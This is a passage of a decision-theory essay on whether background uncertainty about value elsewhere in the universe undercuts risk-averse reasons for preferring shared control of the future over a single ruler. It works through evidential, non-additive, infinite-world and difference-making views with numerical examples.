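Our choice may also be evidence about the background. If people much like us face the same decision in other civilisations, our choosing a ruler may be evidence that they choose rulers too.

Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether this should count. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor offers you two boxes. The first visibly contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if she predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted you would take both. According to evidential decision theory, you should use the probabilities that hold given your choice, and so take only the second box, because people who do so almost always find the million. Under causal decision theory, you should take both, because your choice can't change what is already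 in them.

Wilkinson (2022) argues in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* that evidential decision theory makes risk aversion disappear from moral choices. He assumes that the probabilities that matter are evidential, and that good and bad effects add up and count equally wherever they occur. He also assumes that the universe contains a great many people, probably infinitely many, who face choices like ours, and that more of them are correlated with us than anti-correlated. On these assumptions, choosing the ruler amounts to choosing a long series of rulers with separate results, and Zhao's reasoning about long series then favours the option with the higher expected value.

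Tarsney reports a general consensus that arguments from the long run fail, partly because no real person faces an infinite series of gambles. The evidential version avoids this difficulty because other people make the choices in the series. Even a weak correlation between our choice and theirs can matter. If a thousand civilisations face the running example and our choice makes each of them one percentage point more likely to pick a ruler, the expected gain elsewhere is 1,000 × 0.01 × 10 = 100, ten times the gain here.

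Wilkinson concedes that with finitely many civilisations, some risk-averse rule will still reject the gamble, however long the series. Exponential utility is again an exception to the argument, and REU may be another if r jumps at or near certainty, giving a guarantee special weight.

He therefore turns to an infinite universe, where totals may be infinite and we need another way to compare worlds. He uses a principle called Expansionism, which adds up the differences in value between two worlds within some distance of a point in space and time, then lets that distance grow. One world is better if, whatever the starting point, it eventually comes out ahead and stays ahead. When every correlated civilisation chooses a ruler, the sum of differences grows by 10 per civilisation on average. If the results are independent, the law of large numbers implies that the sum goes to infinity with probability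 1. The world with rulers is then certain to be better, so attitudes to risk make no difference.

Wilkinson argues that our choice is evidence of what similar people will do, though some people will object that our desires already tell us this. He replies that the choice also reveals how people like us act on such desires. He also argues, by induction from the people we know, that those who tend to choose the opposite of what we choose are probably in the minority. If so, they weaken the effect but don't reverse it.

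Because the universe might be finite, choosing the ruler offers some chance of an infinite gain and some chance of a finite loss. A person with bounded utility, or whose function r ignores small probabilities, could still refuse. Wilkinson thinks an infinite universe is too likely for refusing to be reasonable, and says that a probability of 0.01 or even 0.001 would be enough for his conclusion.

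The weakest premise for the choice of a ruler seems to be that results elsewhere are independent enough. Wilkinson allows for some dependence by citing Sergei Bernstein's version of the law of large numbers, which requires the correlation between two civilisations' results to fade to zero as the distance between them grows. Wilkinson finds this highly plausible. It may be true of rescues and medical treatments, but a fact about power, or about which minds have welfare, holds everywhere. With the table's chances of 80 and 20 per cent, the results of any two civilisations have a correlation of 0.36 at any distance.

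If all of them chose rulers, their average value would then settle at either 80 or 20, rather than 50. The evidentialist therefore faces a coin toss between a universe that does twice as well as under shared control and one that does half as well. With r(p) = p², she values the toss at 20 + ¼ × 60 = 35 per civilisation, which is less than the 40 from shared control, so she refuses it. The last column of the table gives her result per civilisation for any number of correlated civilisations large enough for their separate luck to average out. Evidential reasoning removes risks that vary between civilisations, but it multiplies the risk they have in common.

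MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that even someone who favours causal decision theory should take correlated choices elsewhere into account if she has any serious doubt about which theory is right. Causal decision theory treats those choices as part of a background that her own choice doesn't change. But they claim that an altruist should hedge between the theories, and that correlated decision-makers make the stakes much higher if the evidential theory is true. Suppose a thousand civilisations would follow our choice, with independent results. The ruler then leads by about 9,100 in REU on the evidential theory and trails by at most 15 on the causal theory. If the two scores are comparable, a one per cent credence in the evidential theory is enough to favour him.

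This wager is only as strong as the assumption that results are independent. If the chances were 80 and 20 per cent, about 5,000 would count against the ruler under the evidential theory, and hedging between the theories would favour shared control.

### Views on which values don't add up

Many views about populations don't treat the value of the universe as a sum. Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by the average welfare of everyone in them. Adding 100 people with a welfare of 1 raises the average by 0.5 if 100 other people exist and have a welfare of 0, but by only 0.1 if there are 900 others. If the 100 others have a welfare of 2, adding the same people lowers the average by 0.5. The same future can therefore make the world better or worse depending on who else exists.

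Diminishing-value views, which philosophers call variable value views, count extra people almost fully in a small population and hardly at all in a huge one. Egalitarian views subtract something for inequality, which depends on how our descendants' welfare compares with everyone else's. In all these cases, the size of the foreground value depends on the background, so we can't simply add the two.

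Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that many such views come to behave like additive ones when the unaffected population is large enough. For average utilitarianism, the additive counterpart is a critical-level view, which scores a population X by how far its members' welfare exceeds some level c:

V(X) = |X| × (average welfare of X − c)

Here |X| is the number of people in X, and c is the average welfare of the background population. If V(X) is greater than V(Y), average utilitarianism also prefers X once the size of the background population Z satisfies:

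|Z| > (|X| × V(Y) − |Y| × V(X)) / (V(X) − V(Y))

Suppose the background population's average welfare is 0, and compare adding 100 people whose welfare is 1 with adding 40 people whose welfare is 2. Their scores are 100 and 80. If nobody else exists, the average utilitarian prefers the 40 people. With N people in the background, the overall averages are 100/(N + 100) and 80/(N + 40), so she prefers the 100 people once N exceeds 200.

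Variable value views converge on the same critical-level view, though there is no general formula for how large the background must be. Egalitarian views that subtract a penalty for inequality converge on an additive view that gives priority to the worse off, if the penalty depends smoothly on the distribution of welfare and either stays fixed or grows in proportion as the population grows. How much priority the worse off get depends on the distribution of welfare in the background, which has to keep the same shape as the background grows.

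Geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism, an egalitarian view that Tarsney and Thomas examine, never becomes additive in this sense. It ranks everyone from worst off to best off and multiplies the weight of welfare by a constant fraction at each step up. If enough people elsewhere have a welfare of 100, then on this view it is better to add two people at 99 than one at 98 and one at 1,000. In a large world the view gives nearly absolute priority to the worse off, so a theorem about sums doesn't apply to it.

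For the other views, the background must be large compared with the futures at stake. Tarsney and Thomas illustrate this by asking how much average welfare the present generation should give up, per unit of probability, to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent a future population of 10¹⁷. The critical-level view gives an exchange rate of 20 million. Average utilitarianism gives about 4,000 with a background population of 10¹³, and almost exactly 20 million with one of 10²⁰. For a future that spans billions of galaxies, only a background that includes other large civilisations would be large enough.

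The result extends to risky choices if both views rank options by expected value. The two views then agree about which option is better, provided that a large enough background of the right type is certain to exist. This extension doesn't cover dominance or risk-averse rules. Under those rules, the outcome for the ruler depends on what his bad future looks like.

Let the near-best future contain 100 people with a welfare of 1, and let shared control produce 100 people with a welfare of 0.4. If the ruler turns out badly, nobody exists. The total values are then 100, 40 and 0, as in the running example. On the critical-level view, the ruler's lead in expected value is:

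½ × 100(1 − c) − 100(0.4 − c) = 10 + 50c

If average welfare elsewhere is below −0.2, shared control has the higher expected value. In a miserable universe, even 100 moderately happy people raise the average substantially, and the ruler brings a 50 per cent risk of losing them. For an average utilitarian who thinks the average might be that low, shared control gives the better chance of avoiding the worst averages, so she can't treat the ruler as dominant, however large the background is.

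Dominance required that value elsewhere might be terrible for someone who adds up total value, but the same possibility prevents dominance for this average utilitarian. The possibility is also realistic. Tarsney and Thomas think the average is probably close to zero and plausibly negative if most of the background consists of small wild animals, and could be almost anything if it consists of advanced civilisations.

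The conflict disappears if the ruler's bad future contains 100 people with a welfare of 0 instead of nobody. All three futures then have the same population, so c cancels out and the ruler's lead is 10 whatever the average elsewhere is. The additive model is a better guide for average utilitarians who fear a badly run future than for those who fear an empty one.

A person may also reject non-additive views. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* restates a familiar objection to average utilitarianism, which is that whether to create people now shouldn't depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. If the ranking of two outcomes never depends on what they have in common, then value must be additive, given a few other standard assumptions.

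The same intuition is also a problem for the reply from value elsewhere. Someone who thinks ancient Egypt is irrelevant may also think that her uncertainty about it is irrelevant, so that adding the same gamble to two options should never change their ranking. A person violates this principle if she prefers shared control when there is no background uncertainty but prefers the ruler when that uncertainty is wide. But Wilkinson, drawing on work by Jeffrey Russell, shows that no one can consistently accept the principle without exception along with both stochastic dominance and the transitivity of "better than".

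Part of the proof uses the St Petersburg game, which pays 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛ and so on. Suppose option H gives the game only if a coin lands heads, and option T gives it only if the same coin lands tails. The two are equally good because they offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. Suppose H is then added to each. H plus H pays nothing on tails and double prizes on heads, so it has a ½ chance of 0, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of 8 and so on. T plus H always gives the game once, so it has the same chances of 4, 8 and the higher prizes but pays 2 instead of 0 in the remaining half of cases. T plus H therefore dominates H plus H, because the added gamble is perfectly correlated with H and pays off exactly when T doesn't.

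The example works only if the prizes have no upper limit and the theory values the game above any finite amount. Wilkinson shows that anyone who accepts the three principles is committed to such a theory. A cautious person can still think the background is irrelevant to the choice of a ruler, but she needs a more specific reason than a general rule that things a choice doesn't affect never matter to it.

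### An infinite universe

If the universe contains infinitely many civilisations, its total value may be infinite, or undefined if good and bad are both unlimited. Adding 40 or 100 then leaves the total unchanged, so on the simplest reading neither option is better. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, avoid this conclusion with a principle that is part of nearly all theories of infinite value. Under this principle, we compare two worlds by adding up the differences in value at each location. If the worlds differ at only finitely many locations, all the others contribute zero.

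A location could be a person or a region of space and time. Wilkinson (2020) explains in *Infinite aggregation* that a theory of the type he defends can't imply both that a world is better if every region has more value and that a world is better if every person has more value. He chooses regions because comparing worlds person by person leaves too many realistic cases undecided.

For risky options, Tarsney and Wilkinson extend the principle. They take each possible value at each location, multiply it by the difference in its probability between the options, and add up the results. The total then favors the ruler by 10, and the infinite background has no effect. They conclude that when we can affect only a finite part of the universe, we can often reason as though only that part existed.

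This conclusion raises a problem for the reply that is easy to miss. The extended principle favours the ruler because risk neutrality is built into it, and a cautious person has no reason to accept that. She can adopt the weaker principle for comparing worlds and keep her own rule for risk. If she then reasons as though only the part of the universe we can affect existed, she leaves out the background and all its uncertainty, and her choice is between a certain 40 and a coin toss for 100.

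Other extensions also assume risk neutrality. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, discusses a proposal by Frank Arntzenius, Nick Bostrom and Christopher Meacham to replace each option with a world that has the expected value at every location. This proposal ranks an even chance of a world with 2 at every location or one with 0 at every location above the certainty of a world that alternates between 1 and 0, because the gamble's expected value is 1 at every location. A cautious person might well refuse the gamble. Wilkinson rejects the proposal because it violates several principles of decision theory, and suggests taking the expectation of the differences between worlds instead.

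Dominance assumes no particular attitude to risk, so it would be a better basis for the reply. But infinite differences between possible backgrounds don't help the case for the ruler. Suppose infinitely many galaxies elsewhere either all have a value of 1 or all have a value of 2, with equal chance. The second background is infinitely better. Shared control is certain to bring about a world at least as good as the first background plus 40, while the ruler has only a 75 per cent chance of doing so. In the finite case, the background blurred the gap between 40 and 0 because its possible values lay close together on one scale, but here they are infinitely far apart.

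The theorem still applies if the value in some finite region beyond our influence is uncertain enough by itself. We can hold everything outside that region fixed. If value inside it follows a Laplace distribution with λ of at least 122, independently of the rest and of the ruler's success, the ruler dominates whatever the rest is like. But if the rest contains infinitely many civilisations, holding it fixed also settles whether civilisations tend to be good or bad. The remaining uncertainty inside the region is then mostly about how individual civilisations differ, and those independent differences add up to something close to a normal distribution, whose tails are too thin for dominance.

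A follower of REU doesn't need to assume heavy tails, but her choice depends on how large a region she considers. If she includes only what we can affect, she chooses shared control. If she uses Expansionism's method and lets the region grow without limit, the spread of the independent differences also grows without limit, and she prefers the ruler for every region above some size. This seems a natural way to extend her rule, though it again assumes that the ruler's success is independent of how others fare.

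## Leaving the background out: difference-making views and their price

A follower of REU chooses shared control if she considers only the part of the universe that we can affect. Many people would say she is right to ignore the rest. Our uncertainty about galaxies that nobody from Earth will ever reach seems irrelevant to who should control humanity's future.

Tarsney accepts that his result looks odd. It implies that someone may have to take a risk with people's lives because she is uncertain about distant beings whom she cannot affect and who make no difference to what happens locally. Wilkinson finds it overwhelmingly plausible that distant galaxies are as irrelevant to our choices today as ancient Egypt.

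### Whether remote facts can be irrelevant

The simplest version of this idea is about known facts. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, calls it Background Independence:

X is better than Y if and only if X + a is better than Y + a

Here *a* is a fixed outcome somewhere remote, such as a million happy lives in ancient Egypt. Someone who follows REU and whose utility equals value satisfies this principle. The person with square-root utility violates it, because a large enough known background makes her switch to the ruler.

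Wilkinson extends the idea to uncertainty with a story that Russell retells. We know little about the ancient Indus Valley, so someone choosing today might be very unsure how much value it contained. Suppose this uncertainty leads her to prefer a risky option. She could spend years on research to remove the uncertainty, but she already knows that she would then stop preferring the risky option, whatever she found. Wilkinson thinks it absurd that she should need to do the research before changing her preference.

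Someone who follows REU with r(p) = p² is in this position. With a Laplace background and λ = 200, she prefers the ruler by 6.9. If she learned the exact value of the background, she would prefer shared control by 15, whatever that value was. She would give up to 6.9 units of value to avoid learning it, because she foresees that it would lead her to choose what she now considers the worse option.

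This is uncomfortable for her, but the principle she violates is open to doubt. Russell calls it Negative Reflection: if X isn't better than Y given any possible answer to some question, then X isn't better than Y overall. Anyone who thinks that some goods are incomparable has to choose between this principle and stochastic dominance. Suppose that neither a mountain hike nor a play is better than the other, and that adding a free sticker to either wouldn't change this. One option gives the hike and a sticker if a coin lands heads, and the play if it lands tails. The other gives the play on heads and the hike on tails. The first option stochastically dominates the second, because it offers the same chances of the hike and the play, with a sticker added to the hike. But it isn't better given either result of the coin toss.

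Wilkinson defends a restricted version of the principle that adding the same gamble to two options never changes which is better. The restricted version applies only when the background gamble is independent of both options, so it avoids the contradiction in the St Petersburg example. Whatever the background turns out to be worth, the person faces the same choice with every outcome shifted by the same amount, so the differences between outcomes stay the same. Wilkinson suggests that these differences are more fundamental than the absolute values.

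This principle works against a supporter of shared control if she also accepts dominance, although it seems to be what she needs. Suppose the background has a Laplace distribution with λ = 200. The ruler then dominates, so he is the better option with that background. If the background is irrelevant, he must also be the better option without it. The real universe need not be that uncertain, because the argument also works with an imaginary background. Wilkinson notes that his principle and stochastic dominance together imply almost all the verdicts of expected value theory.

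Someone who thinks that independent remote facts are irrelevant therefore has to give up either her caution or stochastic dominance.

### Methuselah's box

In defence, Tarsney argues that remote uncertainty does matter and that a simple case makes this easier to accept. Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist, has a single choice between 100 years of happy life for certain and a 10 per cent chance of 1,500 years, with none otherwise. The gamble has the higher expected value, 150 years against 100, but Tarsney thinks Methuselah may rationally choose either.

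A box will now give Methuselah a further random number of happy or unhappy years, drawn from a Cauchy distribution centred at zero with a scale of 10,000. He will live through the sum of the two numbers, as happy years if the sum is positive and unhappy years if it is negative.

The certain option was attractive because it guaranteed at least 100 happy years, but with the box it no longer does. It now gives him a 50 per cent chance of reaching that total, while the gamble gives him about 50.16 per cent. The gamble also gives him a better chance of reaching any other total he might care about, so it dominates.

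Tarsney then describes Alice, a utilitarian who is equally uncertain about welfare in the rest of the universe. She doesn't care who lives the happy years, so her choice has the same structure as Methuselah's. The last character, Bob, recognises many kinds of moral reason. Tarsney argues that the same reasoning applies to Bob, provided all his reasons add up to a single measure of how choiceworthy an act is.

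Methuselah's case is convincing because he will experience the total himself. Alice's is convincing to anyone who shares her concern with total welfare. Bob's case assumes more, because his uncertainty has to be about how choiceworthy his own act is. If his reasons all concern what his act does to those it affects, distant galaxies add nothing to its choiceworthiness, so they give him no background uncertainty about it.

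### Caring only about what is near or human

A person could leave out the background by caring only about life that began on Earth. But she can't justify this by distance, because a near-best future could spread across billions of galaxies, and many of our descendants would then live as far away as the beings she ignores. She has to say that a happy being matters only if its ancestors came from Earth. This is a possible moral view, but it fits badly with the impartial concern that leads people to care about such distant descendants.

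A milder partiality doesn't remove the background. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) allow that benevolence may involve giving extra weight to one's nearest and dearest. Suppose someone counts each unit of remote value at a hundredth of its full weight. The background is then a hundred times narrower for her, so the ruler dominates only if λ, before the discount, is at least 12,200. If she expects about 5,000 other civilisations, all averaging either 20 or −20, then λ is 100,000 and the ruler still dominates. To prefer shared control under REU with r(p) = p², she would have to count remote value at less than about 1/1,900 of its full weight.

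One could also value what happens here and what happens elsewhere on separate scales. Russell describes a model with one bounded utility function for "near" value and another for "far" value, where the best option maximises the expected sum of the two. The far part has the same expected utility whichever option a person chooses, so it can't affect her ranking. If near utility is the square root of foreground value, at least up to 100, shared control scores 6.3 and the ruler 5, whatever the background is like.

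She respects dominance on her own ranking of worlds, but she no longer ranks worlds by their total value. Raising the value here from 0 to 40 counts for 6.3 on her scale, while raising it from 40 to 100 counts for only 3.7. In Russell's model, once a distant galaxy is good enough, no further improvement there could make up for a large loss here.

This is a version of the mild attitude to star systems, in which each extra unit adds less good than the one before. On her scale the three possible futures are worth 10, 6.3 and 0, so shared control has the higher expected value, and she can choose it without being risk-averse. If her concern for the rest of the universe were unbounded, a wide enough background with suitable tails would even make shared control dominate.

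### How difference-making avoids the result

A more common reason for leaving out the background is that one's choice doesn't change it. Greaves and colleagues define the difference an act makes as how much better the outcome is than if the person had done nothing. For each possible state of the world:

difference = (background + foreground if she acts) − (background + foreground if she does nothing)

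The background appears twice and cancels. Difference-making risk aversion means applying a risk-averse rule to the differences that remain.

Suppose that doing nothing would leave shared control in place. Handing power to the ruler then makes the future either 60 better or 40 worse, with equal chance. With r(p) = p², his score is:

−40 + ¼ × 100 = −15

Doing nothing scores 0, so she keeps shared control at every λ. Correlation between the ruler's success and the background has no effect either. If good rulers here tend to come with good rulers elsewhere, the background value is higher in those states under both options, so it still cancels. She can therefore decide without estimating the size of the universe or the number of civilisations in it.

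Greaves and colleagues think that many donors have this attitude without realising it. They describe Mustafa, who has $1,000 to give to two health charities and thinks each has a 50 per cent chance of doing no net good in the long run. Giving everything to the slightly better charity has the higher expected value, but splitting the money could reduce the chance that he does no good to perhaps 25 per cent. Another donor, Evie, prefers a reliable health programme to a tiny chance of preventing human extinction. Both might call themselves risk-averse, but their choices make sense only if they are averse to risk in how much good they themselves do. Aversion to risk in how good the world is might strengthen the case for preventing catastrophes.

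A supporter of shared control can find out which attitude she has by returning to the negatively correlated background, which is 100 lower if the ruler turns out well and 100 higher if he turns out badly. Anyone averse to risk in total value should prefer the ruler here. A difference-maker still scores him at −15, so she chooses shared control, even though it makes the universe worse on average and less predictable.

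### Choosing the worse prospect for the world

Greaves and colleagues use an example called "Swap and sweeten" to show how difference-making risk aversion violates stochastic dominance. A fair coin determines how good the world will be under each option:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x |
| C | 10 | 20 |

A and C give the same chances of the same totals, so neither is a better prospect for the world. If x is positive, B is as good as C on heads and better on tails. B is therefore a better prospect than both C and A, and it stochastically dominates A.

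A difference-maker subtracts what would have happened if she had done nothing:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 20 + x |

With r(p) = p², A scores 10 and B scores ¼ × (20 + x), so she prefers A as long as x is below 20. If x is 19, she turns down an even chance of 10 or 39 in favour of an even chance of 10 or 20. Someone who maximises the expected square root of the difference has the same limit, since ½√(20 + x) exceeds √10 only when x is above 20. (The 2022 working paper gives 2.5 as the limit for the square root, which doesn't fit the figures in its own table.)

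Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences can't be purely benevolent, because a purely benevolent person prefers one option to another exactly when the first is better. In the running example, a difference-maker likewise chooses shared control when λ is above 122, even though at those values the ruler gives a better chance of reaching any level of total value.

She can reply that she never chooses an option that is certain to turn out worse. In "Swap and sweeten", A is better than B if the coin lands heads. The usual defence of stochastic dominance assumes that only the possible totals and their probabilities matter, and she rejects that assumption. She cares which total comes with which state, because the state determines how things would have gone without her. Her position is therefore consistent, but someone who cares only about how good the world is has no reason to share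 that concern.

### When several people reason this way

The costs become more obvious when more than one person makes such choices. Greaves and colleagues imagine that Rio and Renzo can each take a safe or a risky course. The safe one saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing x lives. The risky one saves either four lives or none, with equal chance, and if both take the risk, exactly one of them will succeed. The table gives the total number of lives saved, after subtracting any harm:

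| | Rio plays safe | Rio takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Renzo plays safe | 4 − 2x | 2 − x or 6 − x |
| Renzo takes the risk | 2 − x or 6 − x | 4 |

For a difference-maker with r(p) = p², the risky course scores ¼ × 4 = 1 and the safe one scores 2 − x. If x is 0.9, both play safe and achieve a total of 2.2. If both had taken the risk, they would have achieved 4 for certain.

Civilisations could fail in the same way. Suppose that two of them face the choice in the running example, and that exactly one of their two possible rulers would turn out well. If both choose rulers, their futures are certain to be worth 100 in total. If both choose shared control, the total is only 80. A difference-maker in each civilisation would still choose shared control, because she considers only the gain of 60 or loss of 40 that she would cause by choosing a ruler instead.

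Benevolent people can also end up with a poor result. Greaves and colleagues describe two friends who want to have lunch together but go to different restaurants because each is wrong about where the other is going. Better information would solve their problem. Rio and Renzo have no false beliefs, and they agree about the odds and about what is good, so only their preferences can explain why they do worse than they could.

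Greaves and colleagues prove that people can avoid such a failure if they agree about the odds and maximise the same expected utility. The combination of choices with the highest expected utility is then stable, since nobody can improve on it by changing only her own choice. They accept that the argument isn't conclusive, because someone could deny that benevolence has to prevent such collective failures. They find that position unattractive, since part of what makes benevolence a virtue is that it does good when people have it.

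Rio and Renzo could avoid the problem by caring about risk in the difference they make together. But it is hard to say why the group should include only the two of them. For the choice of a ruler, the group might include everyone in any civilisation who faces the same choice. Much of the background would then become part of the difference the group makes, so caring about that difference would lead to much the same choices as caring about total value.

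### Meaning, causes and responsibility

A difference-maker might admit that her preference isn't purely benevolent and defend it on other grounds. Greaves and colleagues consider one, the desire for a meaningful life. If Evie spends her money on preventing extinction and it makes no difference, she may feel that her sacrifice was for nothing, whereas if she saves a few children from malaria, she has achieved something significant.

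They find this motive understandable but doubt that it is coherent for most people who hold it, because such people usually hope to find meaning by being benevolent, and in these cases their preferences work against benevolence. The motive also seems more appropriate for a donor than for someone deciding who will control the long-term future. A donor can reasonably want her savings to achieve something, but an official who preferred shared control because it made her own career more reliably significant would be putting that significance ahead of everyone else's prospects.

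*Better difference-making views*, which builds on earlier discussions by Clatterbuck and by Greaves and colleagues, looks for a difference-making view that a consequentialist could accept. Other defences treat difference-making as valuable in itself. For example, a person might want to be an actual cause of good, or might value improvements as well as the states they lead to.

Wanting to be the cause can make things worse. In another case from Greaves and colleagues, Jacinta jumps into a pond to save a drowning child before Abdullah, who would be better at it, has a chance to. Caring only about the size of the improvement you make can also lead to strange hopes. Suppose Jon has this attitude and can help after a landslide. If it is severe, he will save six people and 14 will die, but if it is mild, he will save two and one will die. He will therefore hope that the landslide is severe. Greaves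 and colleagues point out that this hope can't lead him to do anything wrong, since he has no control over the landslide. If he did, its victims would count as part of the difference he made.

Responsibility seems to me a stronger ground for a difference-maker in politics.

Someone who hands power to a ruler who turns out badly is partly to blame for the loss of 40, but nobody can blame her for events in distant galaxies. Many moral theories include duties that limit what each person may do herself. A duty against killing, for example, forbids her to kill one innocent person even to stop others from killing several. Greaves and colleagues leave room for such duties and claim only that they don't come from benevolence. But a duty not to make things worse needs a baseline for comparison, and it is hard to find a good one on difference-making views.

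Someone who cares about total value but knows little about the rest of the universe might also use difference-making as a practical shortcut. The dominance theorems make this hard to defend. Wide uncertainty about an independent background brings most risk-averse rules closer to expected value, so a shortcut that ignores the background becomes less reliable as that uncertainty grows.

### How the default decides the answer

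Now suppose that doing nothing would lead to a single ruler. Moving to shared control would make the future 60 worse if he would have turned out well and 40 better if he would have turned out badly. This scores −60 + ¼ × 100 = −35, so the difference-maker lets the ruler take power. Her values, probabilities and attitude to risk are the same as when she preferred shared control.

Making shared control better than the ruler on average may not change her mind. If it guarantees 55, the change makes things 45 worse or 55 better, and scores:

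−45 + ¼ × 100 = −20

She rejects an option with a higher expected value and a guaranteed outcome, because she is uncertain what the ruler would have done and therefore what difference switching would make. She would switch to shared control only if it guaranteed more than 75. If shared control were the default, she would switch to the ruler only if shared control guaranteed less than 25. For any guarantee between 25 and 75, she keeps the default, whichever it is.

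It isn't obvious what the default is. Many governments, companies and people share power today, which suggests that doing nothing preserves shared control. But if advanced AI makes it possible for one person to control an army or an economy, doing nothing might allow power to concentrate. A difference-maker who expected this would have a reason not to resist it. For the sake of argument, Greaves and colleagues grant that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning, but they note that if it doesn't, this is a further objection to the difference-making view.

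*Better difference-making views* argues that the bias towards the default is very general, because almost any act changes who is lucky and who isn't. Suppose an act would prevent a tornado in one state of the world and cause an equally harmful one in another, equally likely state. The chance of a tornado is the same whether or not the act is done, but a difference-maker counts the act as a risk and prefers not to do it.

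The same bias would affect the choice between two rulers. Suppose that the default ruler will bring 100 or 0, and that a second candidate has the same chances, independently of the first. Replacing the first with the second makes the future 100 better with probability ¼, 100 worse with probability ¼, and otherwise no different. With r(p) = p², this scores:

−100 + (¾)² × 100 + (¼)² × 100 = −37.5

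The difference-maker would therefore keep the first ruler even if the second were certain to bring 37 more than he otherwise would, for a total of either 137 or 37 with equal chance.

### Attempts to remove the bias

*Better difference-making views* proposes several ways to treat the options more evenly. Its examples use concave utility functions, but we can apply the same ideas to the running example with r(p) = p²:

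| Method | Ruler's score | Shared control's score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared control as the default | −15 | 0 | Shared control |
| Ruler as the default | 0 | −35 | Ruler |
| Difference measured both ways, with shared control as the default | 20 | 0 | Ruler |
| Option chosen at random as the default | −13.75 | −23.75 | Ruler |
| Each option as the default in turn, with scores added | −15 | −35 | Ruler |

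Measuring the difference both ways means scoring the move from shared control to the ruler, scoring the reverse move, and subtracting the second score from the first. The result here is −15 − (−35) = 20, twice the ruler's lead in expected value. The result is always twice the lead when r(p) = p², because the penalty for risk is then half the expected gap between two independent draws. Reversing the move changes the sign of every difference but not the size of the gaps, so the two penalties cancel and only expected value remains.

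Another proposal replaces the concave utility function with an S-shaped one, such as the arctangent, which gives less than proportional weight to both large losses and large gains. With equal chances of gaining 60 and losing 40, the gain always counts for more than the loss, so an agent with this function chooses the ruler.

The most complicated proposal, statewise sorting, ranks each option's possible totals from worst to best and compares them rank by rank. Without a background, the ruler is 40 behind in the worse half of cases and 60 ahead in the better half, so he scores −15 again. With an independent Laplace background and λ of at least 122, he is ahead at every rank, so she chooses him. Sorting prevents violations of dominance only by making unaffected beings matter again. *Better difference-making views* suggests that one could leave those beings out before sorting, but acknowledges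 that the method would then no longer respect dominance.

These repairs have problems of their own. If a person uses a random option as the default, for instance, adding a third option can change how she ranks the first two. The repairs also do little to help a supporter of shared control. In the running example, a difference-maker prefers shared control because it is the default, and she loses that preference when she treats the two options evenly.

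### Judging gambles in isolation

Narrow framing may explain why most of the wealthy bank clients whom Mu and colleagues discuss turned down a favourable gamble, but it doesn't show that they chose well. A client can spend her winnings just as she spends the rest of her money, so she has no obvious reason to care about the bet's result separately. Greaves and colleagues make a similar point about health. In their example, a severe illness would take 20 years from Jon's life, of which treatment could restore six, while a mild one would take three years, of which treatment could restore two. Jon would be foolish to hope for the severe illness just because treatment could restore more years.

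Narrow framing can also leave people with less by their own standards. Mu and colleagues cite a result by Rabin and Weizsäcker that people who frame choices narrowly will violate dominance in some combinations of choices, unless their risk attitudes take a special form similar to exponential utility. Suppose someone can choose either $40 for certain or $100 if a coin lands heads, and can also choose either $40 for certain or $100 if the same coin lands tails. If she judges each choice separately using REU with r(p) = p², she takes the certain $40 twice and gets $80, although taking both gambles would have guaranteed her $100.

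If most people in a survey preferred a guaranteed 40 to a coin toss for 100, their reasons would therefore be unclear. Some might have forgotten about the rest of the universe, while others might think it irrelevant to what they should do. Asking them again after describing the background would help tell these groups apart. People who had overlooked it and care about total value would have a reason to reconsider, but committed difference-makers would give the same answer.

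## Which risk-based reasons for shared control survive

Anyone who cares about total value has to count the background value elsewhere in the universe, so whether her caution still favors sharing control depends on the gamble she faces. In the running example, the ruler has a comfortable lead of 10 in expected value and never does worse than an empty future. Changing either feature can raise the threshold far above 122.

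### Four variants of the choice

Suppose first that the ruler can do severe harm. He brings a future worth 100 with a chance of 0.75 or one worth −100 with a chance of 0.25, while shared control still guarantees 40. His expected value is 50, as before, but switching to him now means gaining 60 or losing 140. His riskiness index R therefore satisfies:

¾ exp(−60/R) + ¼ exp(140/R) = 1

The solution is about 404. For an independent Laplace background, he dominates exactly when λ is at least R.

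In the second variant, the original ruler is nearly tied with shared control, which guarantees 49. In the third, the ruler has a 0.999 chance of being decent, which yields 60, and a 0.001 chance of being atrocious, which yields −5,000, while shared control guarantees 40. In the fourth, shared control guarantees 55, which is better than the original ruler's average.

| Choice | Shared control | Ruler's expected value | Option that can dominate | λ needed for dominance | λ at which a person with r(p) = p² picks the ruler |
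|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 40 | 50 | Ruler | 122 | 53 |
| Severe downside | 40 | 50 | Ruler | 404 | 174 |
| Near tie | 49 | 50 | Ruler | 1,250 | 624 |
| Small chance of atrocity | 40 | 54.94 | Ruler | 2,175 | Any, even with no background |
| Shared control better on average | 55 | 50 | Shared control | 248 | None |

In the exponential model of other civilisations, with averages of 20 or −20, the four new thresholds are reached when someone expects about 20, 63, 109 and 12 civilisations. Someone who expects 5,000 is far past all four, but someone who expects 30 is past only two.

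A shortcut explains most of the pattern. If the possible gains and losses are small compared with R, then:

R ≈ variance of the gamble / (2 × lead in expected value)

This approximation gives 125 for the running example, 1,250 for the near tie and 250 for the last variant, all close to the exact figures. It gives 375 for the severe downside, which is a little low, and 856 for the small chance of atrocity, which is much too low. These two are too low because variance treats gains and losses alike, whereas the exact threshold depends heavily on the worst outcome.

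Mu and colleagues prove a cruder bound that always holds. R is at most the square of the largest possible gain or loss, divided by the lead. For the running example, the bound is 60²/10 = 360. For the atrocious ruler, it is about 1.7 million, so in that case it is useful only to someone whose background is enormous.

### Where caution keeps its force longest

The near tie has a high threshold because the ruler's lead is small. If shared control guaranteed 49.9, the threshold would rise to about 12,500. At an exact tie, no background could make either option dominate, so risk aversion can always break the tie.

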